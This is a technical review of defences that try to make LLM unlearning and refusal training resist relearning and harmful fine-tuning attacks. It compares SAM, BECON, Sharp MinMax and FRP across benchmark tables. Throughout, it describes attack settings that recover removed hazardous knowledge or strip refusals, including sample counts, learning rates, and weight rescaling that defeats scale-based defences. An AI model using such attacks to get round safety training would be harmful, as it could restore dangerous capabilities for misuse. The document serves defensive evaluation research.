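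The condition-number terms partly oppose the plateau term. Suppose the two halves of a batch have gradients of $(5, 0)$ and $(-4.9, 0)$. Their average is $(0.05, 0)$, so the loss on the batch is nearly flat, but an attacker who trains on the first half alone has a gradient of size 5 to follow. The unlearning experiments split batches of four examples into two halves, so at each step the condition-number terms steepened the loss on one half and flattened it on the other. The conflict is limited because each condition-number term has a coefficient of 0.005, compared with 1.0 for the plateau term.

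### BECON's results

Nguyen and colleagues compared NPO with NPO plus BECON on Zephyr-7B, using WMDP's biology questions. After three passes through the attack data, NPO's unlearning effectiveness had fallen from 0.74 to 0.49, while the BECON model was still at 0.74. With 60 relearning examples, NPO fell to 0.37, about the level of a model that has forgotten nothing, and BECON fell to 0.64. Training used a radius of 0.01 and the attack used a learning rate of 0.00001, the same values as in the arithmetic above. So the protection can extend well beyond the radius, although the experiment doesn't show whether a wide plateau is the reason.

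This comparison has no SAM baseline, so we can't tell whether BECON improves on the simpler method. It also measures only forgetting, so a model that had lost its general ability would score well too.

The tests on harmful fine-tuning are more extensive. The defender trains Llama-2-7B to refuse dangerous requests, and the attacker, who has the weights, fine-tunes it on harmful answers. The harmful score is the percentage of malicious prompts that get an unsafe answer. Booster, an earlier defence, also penalises the fall in harmful loss after a simulated step but has no condition-number terms.

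| Attack | BECON | Booster | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs | 1.0 | 1.4 | 42.6 |
| 20 epochs | 27.5 | 24.3 | 54.5 |
| 100 epochs | 52.5 | 51.9 | 54.9 |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 28.5 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 34.3 | 34.5 | 56.1 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 54.9 |

BECON blocks the weak attacks almost completely but doesn't help against the strong ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, as their theory predicts for longer attacks and larger learning rates. Booster does about equally well in these single-seed runs, so they provide little evidence that the condition-number terms add anything.

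The ablation uses a different setting, in which a customer fine-tunes the model on an ordinary task and a fifth of the training examples are harmful. The tasks are classifying film reviews (SST2) and news stories (AGNEWS), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The numbers are again harmful scores for Llama-2-7B.

| Defence | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
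| With condition-number terms | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| With plateau term | 13.1 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| With both (BECON) | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The main ablation covers only mathematics, where the two parts clearly work better together, and gives 10.4 instead of 8.9 for the plateau term. On film reviews the combination barely beats the condition-number terms alone, and on news it doesn't beat them at all. For mathematics on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, the condition-number terms alone did slightly better than full BECON (3.1 compared with 4.8). Both parts evidently have some effect, but only some of the tests support the claim that a defence needs both.

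Nguyen and colleagues also adapted Zheng and colleagues' method to Llama-2-7B. The adapted version had harmful scores of 38.6, 38.0 and 27.8 on the three tasks, slightly worse than refusal training alone. Because the method was designed for linear models and adapted by a competitor, this result is evidence against using that version on language models, but weaker evidence about condition numbers in general.

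### Where the prescriptions conflict

Sharp MinMax, one of the rival methods in SAUL's tests, goes directly against SAM on the forget side. Tang and Khanna first select the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. They train the remaining weights with SAM on the retain set. For the selected weights $\theta_F$, they use

$$\min_{\theta_F}\; \ell_f(\theta_F) - \left[\max_{\delta}\, \ell_f(\theta_F + \delta) - \ell_f(\theta_F)\right].$$

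The bracket measures how much a worst-case weight perturbation raises the forget loss. SAM would reduce this increase, but because of the minus sign, training makes it larger here.

The idea came from image classifiers, where Tang and Khanna noticed that SAM kept more accuracy on other images than ordinary training did, but often forgot the chosen ones less thoroughly. They argue that a sharp solution overfits to the particular images, which is useful when a law requires removing exact records. On ImageNet, they scored each method on forgetting, retention and test accuracy combined, by how closely it matched or improved on a model retrained without the forget images. Starting from an ordinarily trained network, Sharp MinMax averaged 87.9, compared with 84.8 for gradient ascent with the best variant of SAM. For the images the network had memorised most strongly, the scores were 86.7 and 79.0.

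The flatness argument implies that Sharp MinMax should be easy to reverse, because a narrow minimum in the forget loss is a narrow maximum in the attacker's loss. Yet Tang and Khanna report that it resisted relearning. They attribute this to the separation between the two sets of weights, which confines the effects of the attack to the sharp region. That would explain why the rest of the model survives an attack, but not why the forgotten images stay forgotten. Image classifiers also differ greatly from language models, where the aim of unlearning is usually to remove a whole topic.

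| Method | Intended change | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| SAM (Fan and colleagues) | Lower sharpness | Forget loss |
| Zheng and colleagues | Higher condition number | Harmful task's loss |
| SpecDef | Higher largest curvature | Loss on any data |
| BECON | Smaller gradient, higher condition number | Attacker's loss |
| Sharp MinMax | Higher sharpness, in selected weights | Forget loss |

Fan and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues disagree partly because they focus on different parts of the attacker's descent. Fan and colleagues want the loss to be flat where the attack starts. Zheng and colleagues want a narrow valley further along, where a large condition number forces small steps. A deep network's loss could have both properties, but the linear model Zheng and colleagues use can't represent this because its loss has the same curvature everywhere.

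SAM still conflicts with SpecDef and BECON, because it is meant to lower the largest curvature at the released weights and they are meant to raise it. The better choice depends on the attacker. A customer who undoes unlearning by accident will probably use a standard training recipe with a fixed learning rate, which may restore little of what was unlearned if the loss landscape is flat. A determined attacker will try several learning rates, and low curvature leaves more of them usable.

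### Rescaling the weights

All of these methods measure curvature with respect to the weights, but different weights can define exactly the same model. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 against the theory that flat minima explain why networks generalise. For example, a model with weights $a$ and $b$ might multiply its input by $ab$, with a target output equal to the input. For an input of 1, the largest curvature of half the squared error is $a^2 + b^2 = 2$ at $a = b = 1$, and about 100 at $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. Both models give the same output for every input, so we can't infer what a model has learned from the sharpness of its minimum alone.

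Language models can be rescaled in similar ways. In an attention layer, for example, we can double the matrix that produces the values and halve the output matrix that follows. Where no such pair of matrices exists, Rosati and colleagues create one by inserting a linear layer. Their method, SpecDef, uses the rescaling behind this objection as a defence.

One reply is to measure perturbations relative to the weights. If both weights in the small model grow by one percent, $ab$ becomes 1.0201 at either setting. Adaptive SAM, which Tang and Khanna used alongside the standard version, similarly scales its perturbations with the weights, and adversarial weight perturbation does so layer by layer. Ordinary training also rarely produces extreme rescalings, so comparisons of flatness between similarly trained models can still be informative.

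A further reply for relearning is that the attacker's optimiser is also sensitive to scale. Plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.03 is stable near $(1, 1)$ but diverges near $(10, 0.1)$. With Adam, a step that lowers each weight by 0.01 changes the product $ab$ by 2 percent at $(1, 1)$ and by 10 percent at $(10, 0.1)$, so the sharper version is easier to change. Sharpness in the released coordinates therefore affects an attack, in a way that depends on the optimiser.

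However, an attacker who holds the weights can rescale them too. Before fine-tuning, they can turn $(10, 0.1)$ back into $(1, 1)$ without any forget data and without changing any outputs. This removes any resistance that comes only from the scale of the weights, whether the defender made the landscape flatter or sharper.

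## How much protection have the experiments found?

Fan and colleagues themselves ran the first attacks on SAM-trained models. They unlearned WMDP's biology material from Zephyr-7B-beta with 125 steps of NPO, using biosecurity texts as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. For SAM, they chose a perturbation radius of 0.01 after searching between 0.001 and 0.1. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20, 40 or 60 forget examples for one pass, or on 20 examples for up to three passes, and averaged the results over five random draws of attack data.

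The table gives unlearning effectiveness (UE), which was about 0.36 before unlearning, and each unlearned model's MMLU score before the attack. SAM and the other smoothing methods apply to the forget loss.

| Method | MMLU, % | No attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 2 passes | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
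| NPO + SAM | 42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| NPO + randomised smoothing | 41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Gradient difference | 43 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
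| Gradient difference + SAM | 46 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 57 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| RMU + SAM | 57 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

NPO removed about 38 points of accuracy on the hazardous questions. Relearning on 20 examples restored 17 of those points without SAM and 4 with it. Relearning on 60 examples restored 37 points without SAM and 29 with it. SAM therefore blocked most of the recovery from 20 examples, but 60 examples still restored about three quarters of the lost accuracy.

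SAM scores 0.59 against plain NPO's 0.37 after three passes over 20 examples, but only 0.45 against 0.37 after one pass over 60 fresh examples. The model reads 60 passages in both attacks, and plain NPO's score is the same in both, so SAM protects much less against fresh text than against repeated text. Randomised smoothing, which equals SAM against 40 fresh examples, scores almost the same in the two 60-passage attacks (0.41 and 0.42). Someone who can find 20 passages on biology can usually find 60, so the results for fresh examples are the better guide to a deliberate attack.

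General damage to the model can't explain SAM's advantage here. With gradient difference, SAM raised UE after a 20-example attack from 0.45 to 0.65, while MMLU also rose, from 43 to 46 percent. With NPO, SAM lowered MMLU by two points. The base methods, however, do reduce general ability. Zephyr scores about 58 percent on MMLU before unlearning, and every model in the table that resists the attack well scores at least 12 points lower.

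RMU, which loses almost none, also gains almost nothing from SAM. Fan and colleagues think this is because RMU changes only three layers, while the attacker can change all 32. They support this explanation with the finding that perturbing layers 1 to 7 during training gave more resistance than perturbing only layers 5 to 7. This mismatch may not be the whole reason, since the weight change that most raises RMU's forget loss does not necessarily restore answers.

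The researchers also tried relearning with 60 examples of unrelated text from news reports, school mathematics or film reviews. The SAM model kept a higher UE than plain NPO in all three cases. This matters because customers can undo unlearning by accident when they fine-tune a model on unrelated text.

### Copyrighted text and the choice of radius

The gains were smaller on MUSE. Fan and colleagues ran NPO for ten passes on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on forget data. Lower scores are better except in the last column, which was measured before the attack.

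| Model | Verbatim recall, before → after attack | Knowledge of forget set, before → after attack | Retain-set knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, no unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| News, NPO | 0 → 56.6 | 43.9 → 57.6 | 41.6 |
| News, NPO + SAM | 0 → 51.5 | 42.3 → 54.7 | 42.6 |
| Books, no unlearning | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| Books, NPO | 0 → 67.5 | 0 → 45.3 | 34.7 |
| Books, SAM with $\rho = 0.001$ | 0 → 70.9 | 0 → 42.5 | 37.4 |
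| Books, SAM with $\rho = 0.01$ | 0 → 58.4 | 0 → 38.3 | 35.5 |
| Books, SAM with $\rho = 0.1$ | 0 → 53.0 | 0 → 40.5 | 23.9 |

After the attack on the news models, verbatim recall returned to 97 percent of its original level with plain NPO and 88 percent with SAM. The strength of that attack is unclear because the paper's text gives 75, 100 and 125 examples, a figure caption gives 200 to 400 for the books and 400 to 600 for the news, and the tables don't give a size.

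The last four rows show the effect of the radius. With a radius of 0.1, the model had forgotten everything before the attack and had the lowest verbatim recall of the four afterwards. These results don't support Fan and colleagues' claim that this radius stops the model from forgetting effectively, but the model's retain-set knowledge did fall to 23.9. A radius of 0.001 left verbatim recall slightly worse than no SAM. So 0.01 is a sensible compromise among the three values tried, but each is ten times the last, and the best setting for these books could easily lie between them.

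### A re-test with held-out facts

Xiao and colleagues tested SAM against a much harder attack on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions from a deduplicated version of WMDP, plus a set of twentieth-century events and their dates. For each WMDP question, the forget set contained three short sentences stating the relevant facts. They unlearned all the facts, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them (retraining on T) and tested it on the remaining fifth. The attack ran for 100 passes on WMDP and 30 on the dates. They reported the highest accuracy reached during the attack, after smoothing over neighbouring passes.

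SAM was added to several base methods, including MLP Breaking and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR). MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers toward right angles with their original values. CIR filters each weight update to remove the directions common to many texts. The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack, so lower is better.

| Base method | Cyber, without → with SAM | Biology, without → with SAM | Dates, without → with SAM |
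|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.0 → 57.7 | 69.0 → 62.4 | 64.0 → 63.7 |
| NPO | 57.1 → 57.7 | 66.7 → 61.9 | 63.4 → 62.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 → 53.5 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 64.3 → 65.6 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 → 49.2 | 47.6 → 33.0 | 37.4 → 36.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 → 47.4 | 58.8 → 48.5 | 51.5 → 47.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 → 28.5 | 29.7 → 31.4 | 39.4 → 36.9 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity, 64.0 on biology and 68.4 on the dates. The model unlearned with NPO and SAM, Fan and colleagues' best combination, therefore regained all of the cybersecurity accuracy it had lost and nearly all of the biology accuracy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM brings limited, inconsistent gains and often reduces general ability.

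That description is fair for the first three rows but too harsh for the rest. MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM reached the lowest cybersecurity score of any method on Llama-3.1-8B, 28.5. That is better than the 31.6 of the paper's own proposal, minor component unlearning (MCU), which steers forgetting away from the directions in which activations vary most, and its MMLU score is also slightly higher, at 65.3 against 64.7. The largest gain in the table, from 47.6 to 33.0 on biology, came with a drop in MMLU from 63.7 to 57.2.

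The row for MLP Breaking with SAM on the dates looks like a mistake, because all five of its numbers are identical to those in the cybersecurity row. In the 17 comparisons that don't use this row, SAM lowered accuracy after the attack in 13, but by more than four points in only six.

Many of the smaller differences mean little, because the scores are based on a fifth of the questions, about 41 on cybersecurity and 29 on biology. If each answer were scored as right or wrong, a score near 50 percent on 29 questions would have a standard error of about nine points. The actual noise is smaller, because accuracy is the average probability of the correct option and all methods face the same questions. But the table doesn't report the spread across runs, so a gap of one or two points isn't evidence that either method is better.

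### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the length of the attack. On WMDP, Fan and colleagues never let the attacker read more than 60 passages. If Xiao and colleagues trained on all three sentences for each biology question in T, their attacker read about 345 sentences a hundred times, or roughly 35,000 in total. The sentences are shorter than the passages, but this is still far more text. Reporting the highest accuracy instead of the accuracy at a fixed step also favours the attacker.

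Both results could then be right if SAM delays relearning but doesn't prevent it in a long attack. The test by Rosati and colleagues fits this explanation, since SAM's small lead in their slowest attack nearly disappeared at a learning rate ten times higher.

Unlearning procedures also differed between the studies. Xiao and colleagues stopped each run when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by a set amount, which differed by method. On cybersecurity, plain NPO ran until that loss was 58 percent above its starting value, while NPO with SAM stopped at 10 percent. MMLU scores were nearly the same (60.6 and 60.1), but the SAM model had more knowledge left before the attack, with 27.7 percent accuracy on the forget questions against 23.9 for plain NPO, possibly because it had undergone less unlearning.

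The choice of retain set could matter too. Fan and colleagues protected general Wikipedia text, which lets a model lose biology as a whole. Xiao and colleagues protected harmless text from the same field as the forget set, so their models had to forget more selectively. An attacker may have to restore much of the ordinary biology in Fan and colleagues' models before any hazardous answer returns, but neither study tests this.

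Tuning is harder to judge. On the Harry Potter books, SAM did nothing useful at a radius of 0.001, and at 0.1 the model lost a third of its retain-set knowledge, so a poorly chosen radius can hide any benefit. In their experimental details, Xiao and colleagues describe searching seven values of MCU's main setting but give no radius for SAM. The best radius for Zephyr and passages from the biology literature may not suit Llama and short factual sentences.

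### Other tests of SAM

In several later papers, researchers used NPO with SAM as a baseline for their own methods. They had less incentive to tune the baseline carefully, so their results are more convincing when they agree with each other. In the Harry Potter test by Lang and colleagues, SAM reduced relearning but also reduced retain-set knowledge. Lee and colleagues found that it fell behind other methods under stronger attacks.

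*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a poor result on real-world facts. After 400 steps of unlearning with a SAM coefficient of 0.01, the model's worst-case accuracy on the forgotten facts was 15 percent. Fine-tuning on facts from outside both the forget set and the retain set raised it to 58 percent. SAM didn't stop the attack, but these figures don't show whether it did better than plain NPO would have. The paper also reports that a small hyperparameter search was not enough to make the method work in every setting.

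Yan et al. found that on the Harry Potter books, NPO with SAM lost nearly all retain-set knowledge after enough unlearning, much as gradient ascent does. They saw a similar collapse during relearning. Fan et al. report a retain-set score of 35.5 on the same benchmark. The difference may be due to when training stops, which makes the stopping rule part of the method in practice. Collapse during relearning also complicates the scoring, because a model that no longer produces sensible text will show little recovered knowledge.

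According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO with SAM is as robust as TAR, a defence that simulates whole fine-tuning runs, and needs only a small fraction of the computation. Matching TAR's robustness is less impressive as protection, though, because independent testers broke TAR with modest changes to the attack.

Tang and Khanna ran a small test on image classifiers. They retrained unlearned networks on the whole forget set for one pass at three learning rates and measured the rise in accuracy on those images. Where unlearning had used random labels, adaptive SAM cut the rise from 7.1 to 6.2 points at the lowest rate and from 9.6 to 8.4 at the highest. Where it had used gradient ascent, adaptive SAM cut the rise only from 8.6 to 8.5 at the lowest rate and increased it from 12.8 to 13.0 at the highest. These figures are for networks that began with ordinary training.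 Without adaptive SAM, Sharp MinMax, which deliberately sharpens the forget loss, relearned more than any other method, with a rise of 13.1 points at the lowest rate. Adding adaptive SAM cut that to 8.3.

### Forgetting objects that aren't in the picture

The most favourable independent result comes from models that describe images. In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to stop such models from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. They started from an existing unlearning method, EFUF, which uses an automatic image-text matching score to sort phrases in the model's captions into accurate and invented ones. EFUF then trains the model to make the invented phrases less likely and the accurate ones more likely, with a further loss on whole captions to keep the language fluent.

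SARE applies SAM, with a radius of 0.05, to the loss on the invented phrases. Training took one pass over about 30,000 samples and changed only the layers that connect the image part of the model to the language part. Because so little of the model trains, each step took only 7 percent longer than under EFUF.

Two attacks followed. One fine-tuned the model on 60, 100 or 140 samples of the data that had caused the false descriptions. The other trained it on about 10,000 samples from the original training data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object.

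| Stage | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| After unlearning | 41.8 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| 60 relearning samples | 45.8 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 42.3 |
| 100 relearning samples | 46.5 | 35.4 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| 140 relearning samples | 48.9 | 34.6 | 59.1 | 45.8 |
| LoRA, about 10,000 samples | 48.2 | 37.9 | 58.6 | 47.2 |

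On LLaVA, relearning on 140 samples undid nearly all of EFUF's improvement and almost none of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, the attack undid 15.5 of EFUF's 26.0 points of improvement and 8.5 of SARE's 32.3. Human judges who checked 100 LLaVA captions saw the same pattern. The number of captions with errors rose from 24 to 29 under EFUF and stayed at 21 under SARE.

SAM may not account for all of SARE's resistance to relearning. SARE was six or seven points ahead before any attack, whereas in Fan and colleagues' experiments SAM made no difference to forgetting before the attack. The ablation removes whole parts of the training data, but no run keeps SARE's loss weights while switching off the perturbation. Such a run would show how much of the resistance comes from SAM and how much from stronger unlearning.

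The method is also sensitive to the perturbation radius. In a separate sweep on LLaVA, without relearning, the percentage of false captions was 44.0 at a radius of 0.01, 29.1 at 0.05, 29.5 at 0.10 and 50.2 at 0.15. Fang and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.15 to an excessive perturbation. On most measures, including the wording of its captions, that model looks much like the original LLaVA, so it may not have unlearned anything. The setting that gave 29.1 in the sweep gave 34.4 in the main results. Different test images might explain this, but the five-point gap is nearly as large as SARE's initial lead over EFUF.

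False captions are also an unusual unlearning target because the image contains the correct answer. A model can suppress the error by relying more on the image. A model that has unlearned a fact about a pathogen has no such substitute, so the result may not carry over to hazardous knowledge.

### What a fair attack test needs

An attacker can choose the learning rate, the optimiser, the number of steps and the data, so each defence should be tested against the strongest attack found for it. Fan and colleagues varied the amount and source of the data and the number of passes, but report no sweep over learning rates. The results of Rosati and colleagues show why a sweep is needed. SAM's five-point lead in their slowest attack would look like real protection if they had not also tried a faster one.

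Adding more attacks helps only if they work. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests its own unlearning method against NPO and RMU, varies all four of these choices. With plain gradient descent as the optimiser, the attack recovered nothing from any model. With Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, it wrecked every model's general ability. Neither result is evidence about robustness. The paper therefore counts only settings in which at least one method's recovery score rises by at least 0.10. The ranking of methods was clearest when the attack combined forget and retain data, and less stable when it used either alone.

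Tests should measure general ability after the attack as well as before it, since a broken model also answers hazardous questions badly. They should also record accuracy throughout the attack, because an attacker can save the best version of the model. A defence that fails at step 50 has therefore failed even if the model is broken by step 500.

For a fair comparison, models should have the same general ability and have forgotten the same amount before the attack. If one model begins at 20 percent accuracy and another at 30, and both end at 40, the second rises less, but the attacker ends up with just as much of the knowledge. Xiao and colleagues corrected for this when comparing MLP Breaking and CIR with and without MCU. They saved a copy of the model after every pass of unlearning, attacked each copy, and compared copies that had forgotten equally well. On cybersecurity, the correction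 reduced MCU's advantage, measured by the rise in accuracy, from 11.3 points to 6.6. They didn't do this for SAM, where the starting scores differed by up to 20 points.

A fair comparison also requires tuning each method with equal effort and repeating both the unlearning and the attack. Fan and colleagues varied the attack data across five trials, so it is unclear how much the outcome depends on the particular unlearned model. In one setting, Rosati and colleagues found a standard deviation of 25 steps for plain NPO, which is larger than SAM's apparent advantage there.

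Finally, evaluators should run the same attack on a model that never learned the forget set, because a model can learn new knowledge from the attack data as well as recover old knowledge. Suppose that after the attack the original model scores 66 percent, the model without the knowledge scores 36, and the defended model scores 51. The original model is 30 points above the model without the knowledge and the defended model is 15 above it, so half the original advantage survived unlearning. If the defended model scored 26 before the attack, 10 of the 25 points it gained could be new learning rather than recovery.

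*Distance Is Not Enough* includes such a reference model, trained only on the retain data. Fan and colleagues don't include one. MUSE supplies models trained without the books and the news articles, so this check would have taken them little extra work. For WMDP, the reference would be a whole language model trained without the hazardous text, which few groups can afford. Held-out facts, as in retraining on T, are the cheaper substitute.

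## Is flatness what makes an unlearned model resist?

The attack tests support the claim that smoothing methods such as SAM slow relearning, at least in short attacks. They are weaker evidence that flatness is the reason, because SAM can also change how far the weights move during unlearning, which weights move, and how thoroughly the model forgets. Any of these could slow an attacker.

### Pictures of the landscape

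Fan and colleagues support the flatness explanation mainly with plots. They draw two vectors of Gaussian noise, $r_1$ and $r_2$, with one entry per weight, and plot

$$z = \ell(\theta_u + x\, r_1 + y\, r_2),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss on the forget set. The unlearned model sits at $x = y = 0$, and the height at every other point shows how badly a randomly altered copy of it predicts the forget text. Around the plain NPO model the surface is sharp. Around the models trained with SAM, randomised smoothing, a gradient penalty, a curvature penalty or weight averaging, it is much smoother, and all five recovered less than plain NPO when relearning on 20 examples.

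The plots use the attacker's loss, so NPO's fading gradient can't produce a misleading flat region. Fan and colleagues conclude that robustness is closely related to the smoothness of the forget loss. On the retain set, the surfaces look almost the same for the original model, plain NPO and the smoothed versions, so it is less likely that smoothing made the model less sensitive to weight changes on all text. But smoothing could have changed something else that is specific to the forget set.

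Smoothing might have made the model forget more, for example. This wouldn't show up in unlearning effectiveness, because the NPO variants all start within 0.02 of the 0.75 that random guessing would give. At that point accuracy can hardly fall further, though the prediction loss can still rise. Fan and colleagues also compared the models' output probabilities during jailbreaks with the original model's. Plain NPO left the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens nearly unchanged, while the smoothed versions changed them more, so smoothing seems to have removed something that plain NPO did not.

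The models may also have moved quite different distances from the original, even if they took the same number of unlearning steps, because Fan and colleagues searched over a fourfold range of learning rates, from 0.0000025 to 0.00001.

Their study of RMU comes closer to varying flatness directly. They compared plain RMU with two versions that used SAM, one perturbing only the layers that RMU updates (5 to 7) and the other perturbing layers 1 to 7. The loss surface was sharp for plain RMU, slightly smoother for the first version and smoother again for the second. Resistance to relearning with three passes over 20 examples rose in the same order. But the effect was small, as even the version that perturbed seven layers ended only 0.05 above plain RMU in unlearning effectiveness.

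RMU's forget loss also limits what SAM can do here. If the loss uses the activations at layer 7, as the choice of trained layers suggests, it does not depend on the weights in layers 8 to 32. It is then perfectly flat with respect to those 25 layers, which the attacker can change. This flatness offers no protection because the attacker minimizes a different loss, which does depend on those layers.

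### What a random slice can miss

A plane through two random directions almost never contains the path an attack will take. Suppose the prediction loss of a model with seven billion weights has a gradient of length 10. Along a random direction the slope is typically 10 divided by 84,000, or about 0.0001, so a step of length 1 changes the loss too little to see on a plot. A visible bump requires a much larger step. Shifting every weight by about 0.001, for example, is a step of length 84, or 8,400 times SAM's radius of 0.01. The plots therefore measure how well forgetting survives a large random disturbance. That is useful to know if someone rounds the weights, but fine-tuning does not move them in a random direction.

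Random slices, like random weight noise, show only the approximate average curvature. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness as the curvature along the sharpest direction and notes that other works define it differently. By the paper's definition, a model can be very sharp and still look flat in nearly every random slice.

Fan and colleagues also don't quantify flatness in their plots, so the plots can't show whether the flattest of the five smoothed models resisted relearning best. Tang and Khanna measure flatness in their image classifiers with a basin ratio, the percentage of perturbed networks whose loss stays within half a standard deviation of the unperturbed network's loss. SAM raised this ratio, as expected, but Tang and Khanna were surprised that networks trained without SAM could also become flatter after unlearning. They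 suspect that gradient ascent undid some overfitting. If unlearning can flatten the loss landscape by itself, flatness may sometimes be a by-product of forgetting rather than a cause of lasting forgetting.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) tests whether flatness alone explains why "grokked" networks, which began to generalise long after fitting their training data, are easier to unlearn. Grokked networks have flatter loss landscapes, so the paper compares them with networks trained by SAM, which are meant to be flat without having grokked. After gradient ascent on 30 percent of a set of house-number photographs, accuracy on the forget images was 12.7 percent for networks that had not yet grokked, 9.1 for SAM networks and 1.7 for grokked ones. Accuracy on the retained images was 30.4, 33.3 and 38.7 percent respectively. The paper concludes that flatness alone can't explain the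 benefit of grokking. That follows only if the SAM networks were at least as flat as the grokked ones. The test also measured how well the networks forgot, not whether they relearned.

### How far the weights moved

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) proposes a simpler predictor of relearning, the distance unlearning has moved the weights from the original model. It also considers linear mode connectivity, the absence of a loss barrier on the straight line between two models. The intuition is that an attacker needs longer to return from a distant model, and longer still if a barrier lies on the straight path back.

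Most unlearned models are still close to the original model in weight space. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports that NPO moved the weights of Llama-3.2-1B a distance of about 0.75 on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, Adam's first step at a learning rate of 0.00001 can have a length of 0.35, so three such steps in the right direction would more than cover the distance back. It is therefore unsurprising that a short attack works.

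Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. Adding noise to every weight also moves a model far from the original, but the result is hard to restore only because the model is broken. And although RMU moved the same model 0.77, almost exactly as far as NPO, the RMU model recovered about three times as much in the strongest attack.

### Which weights moved

*Distance Is Not Enough* proposes that where unlearning changes the weights matters more than how much it changes them. In a linear layer, each weight's gradient has the activation of its input channel as a factor. If a channel is active on the forget data but inactive on the attack data, the attack can't change that channel's weights. Unlearning that changes only those weights should therefore survive the attack.

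The paper turns this into a score, the forget-retain alignment gap. Let $W_{ij}$ be an original weight, and let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the sizes of the activation in its input channel on forget and retain data. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the importance of the weight to each set is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\, \frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\, \frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}.$$

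With $D$ for the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the score is

$$\text{gap} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first has an activation of 4 on forget data and 1 on retain data, and the second has the reverse, so $F = (4, 0.25)$ and $R = (0.25, 4)$. If unlearning changes only the first weight, the gap is $0.998 - 0.062 = 0.94$. If it changes both equally, the gap is zero, however large the change.

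Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) is an unlearning method based on the same principle. It ranks weights by their importance to the forget set, with a bonus for larger weights and a penalty $\beta$ for importance to the retain set, and sets the highest-ranked ones to zero. The table compares FRP with other methods on Llama-3.2-1B, with results averaged over three forget-set sizes. The attack fine-tunes the model on forget and retain data together. Extraction strength measures how readily the model reproduces the forgotten answers, so lower is better. A model trained without the forget set scores 0.06 before the attack and 0.07 after it.

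| Method | Distance from original | Alignment gap | Extraction strength, before → after attack | Utility after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.09 → 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.12 → 0.44 | 0.60 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.11 → 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.52 |
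| FRP, $\beta = 0.15$ | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.53 |
| FRP, $\beta = 0$ | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.46 |

(A difference between two cosines of non-negative numbers can't exceed 1, so the published scores must be on some other scale.)

To compare the predictors, the paper ranks 30 models that had kept their general ability. The models cover five methods, three forget-set sizes and two model sizes. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. The correlation was −0.78 for the alignment gap and −0.36 for distance. Without the FRP models, which might favour a score built on the same idea as FRP, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

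The gap clearly separates pruning from ordinary unlearning. Among the four ordinary methods, however, average recovery in the table rises with the gap, the exact reverse of the expected order. The paper says that the score ranks such methods only coarsely. The correlations count each forget-set size as a separate data point, so they may partly reflect differences between sizes. The pruned models also have lower utility after the attack, which could partly explain their low extraction scores.

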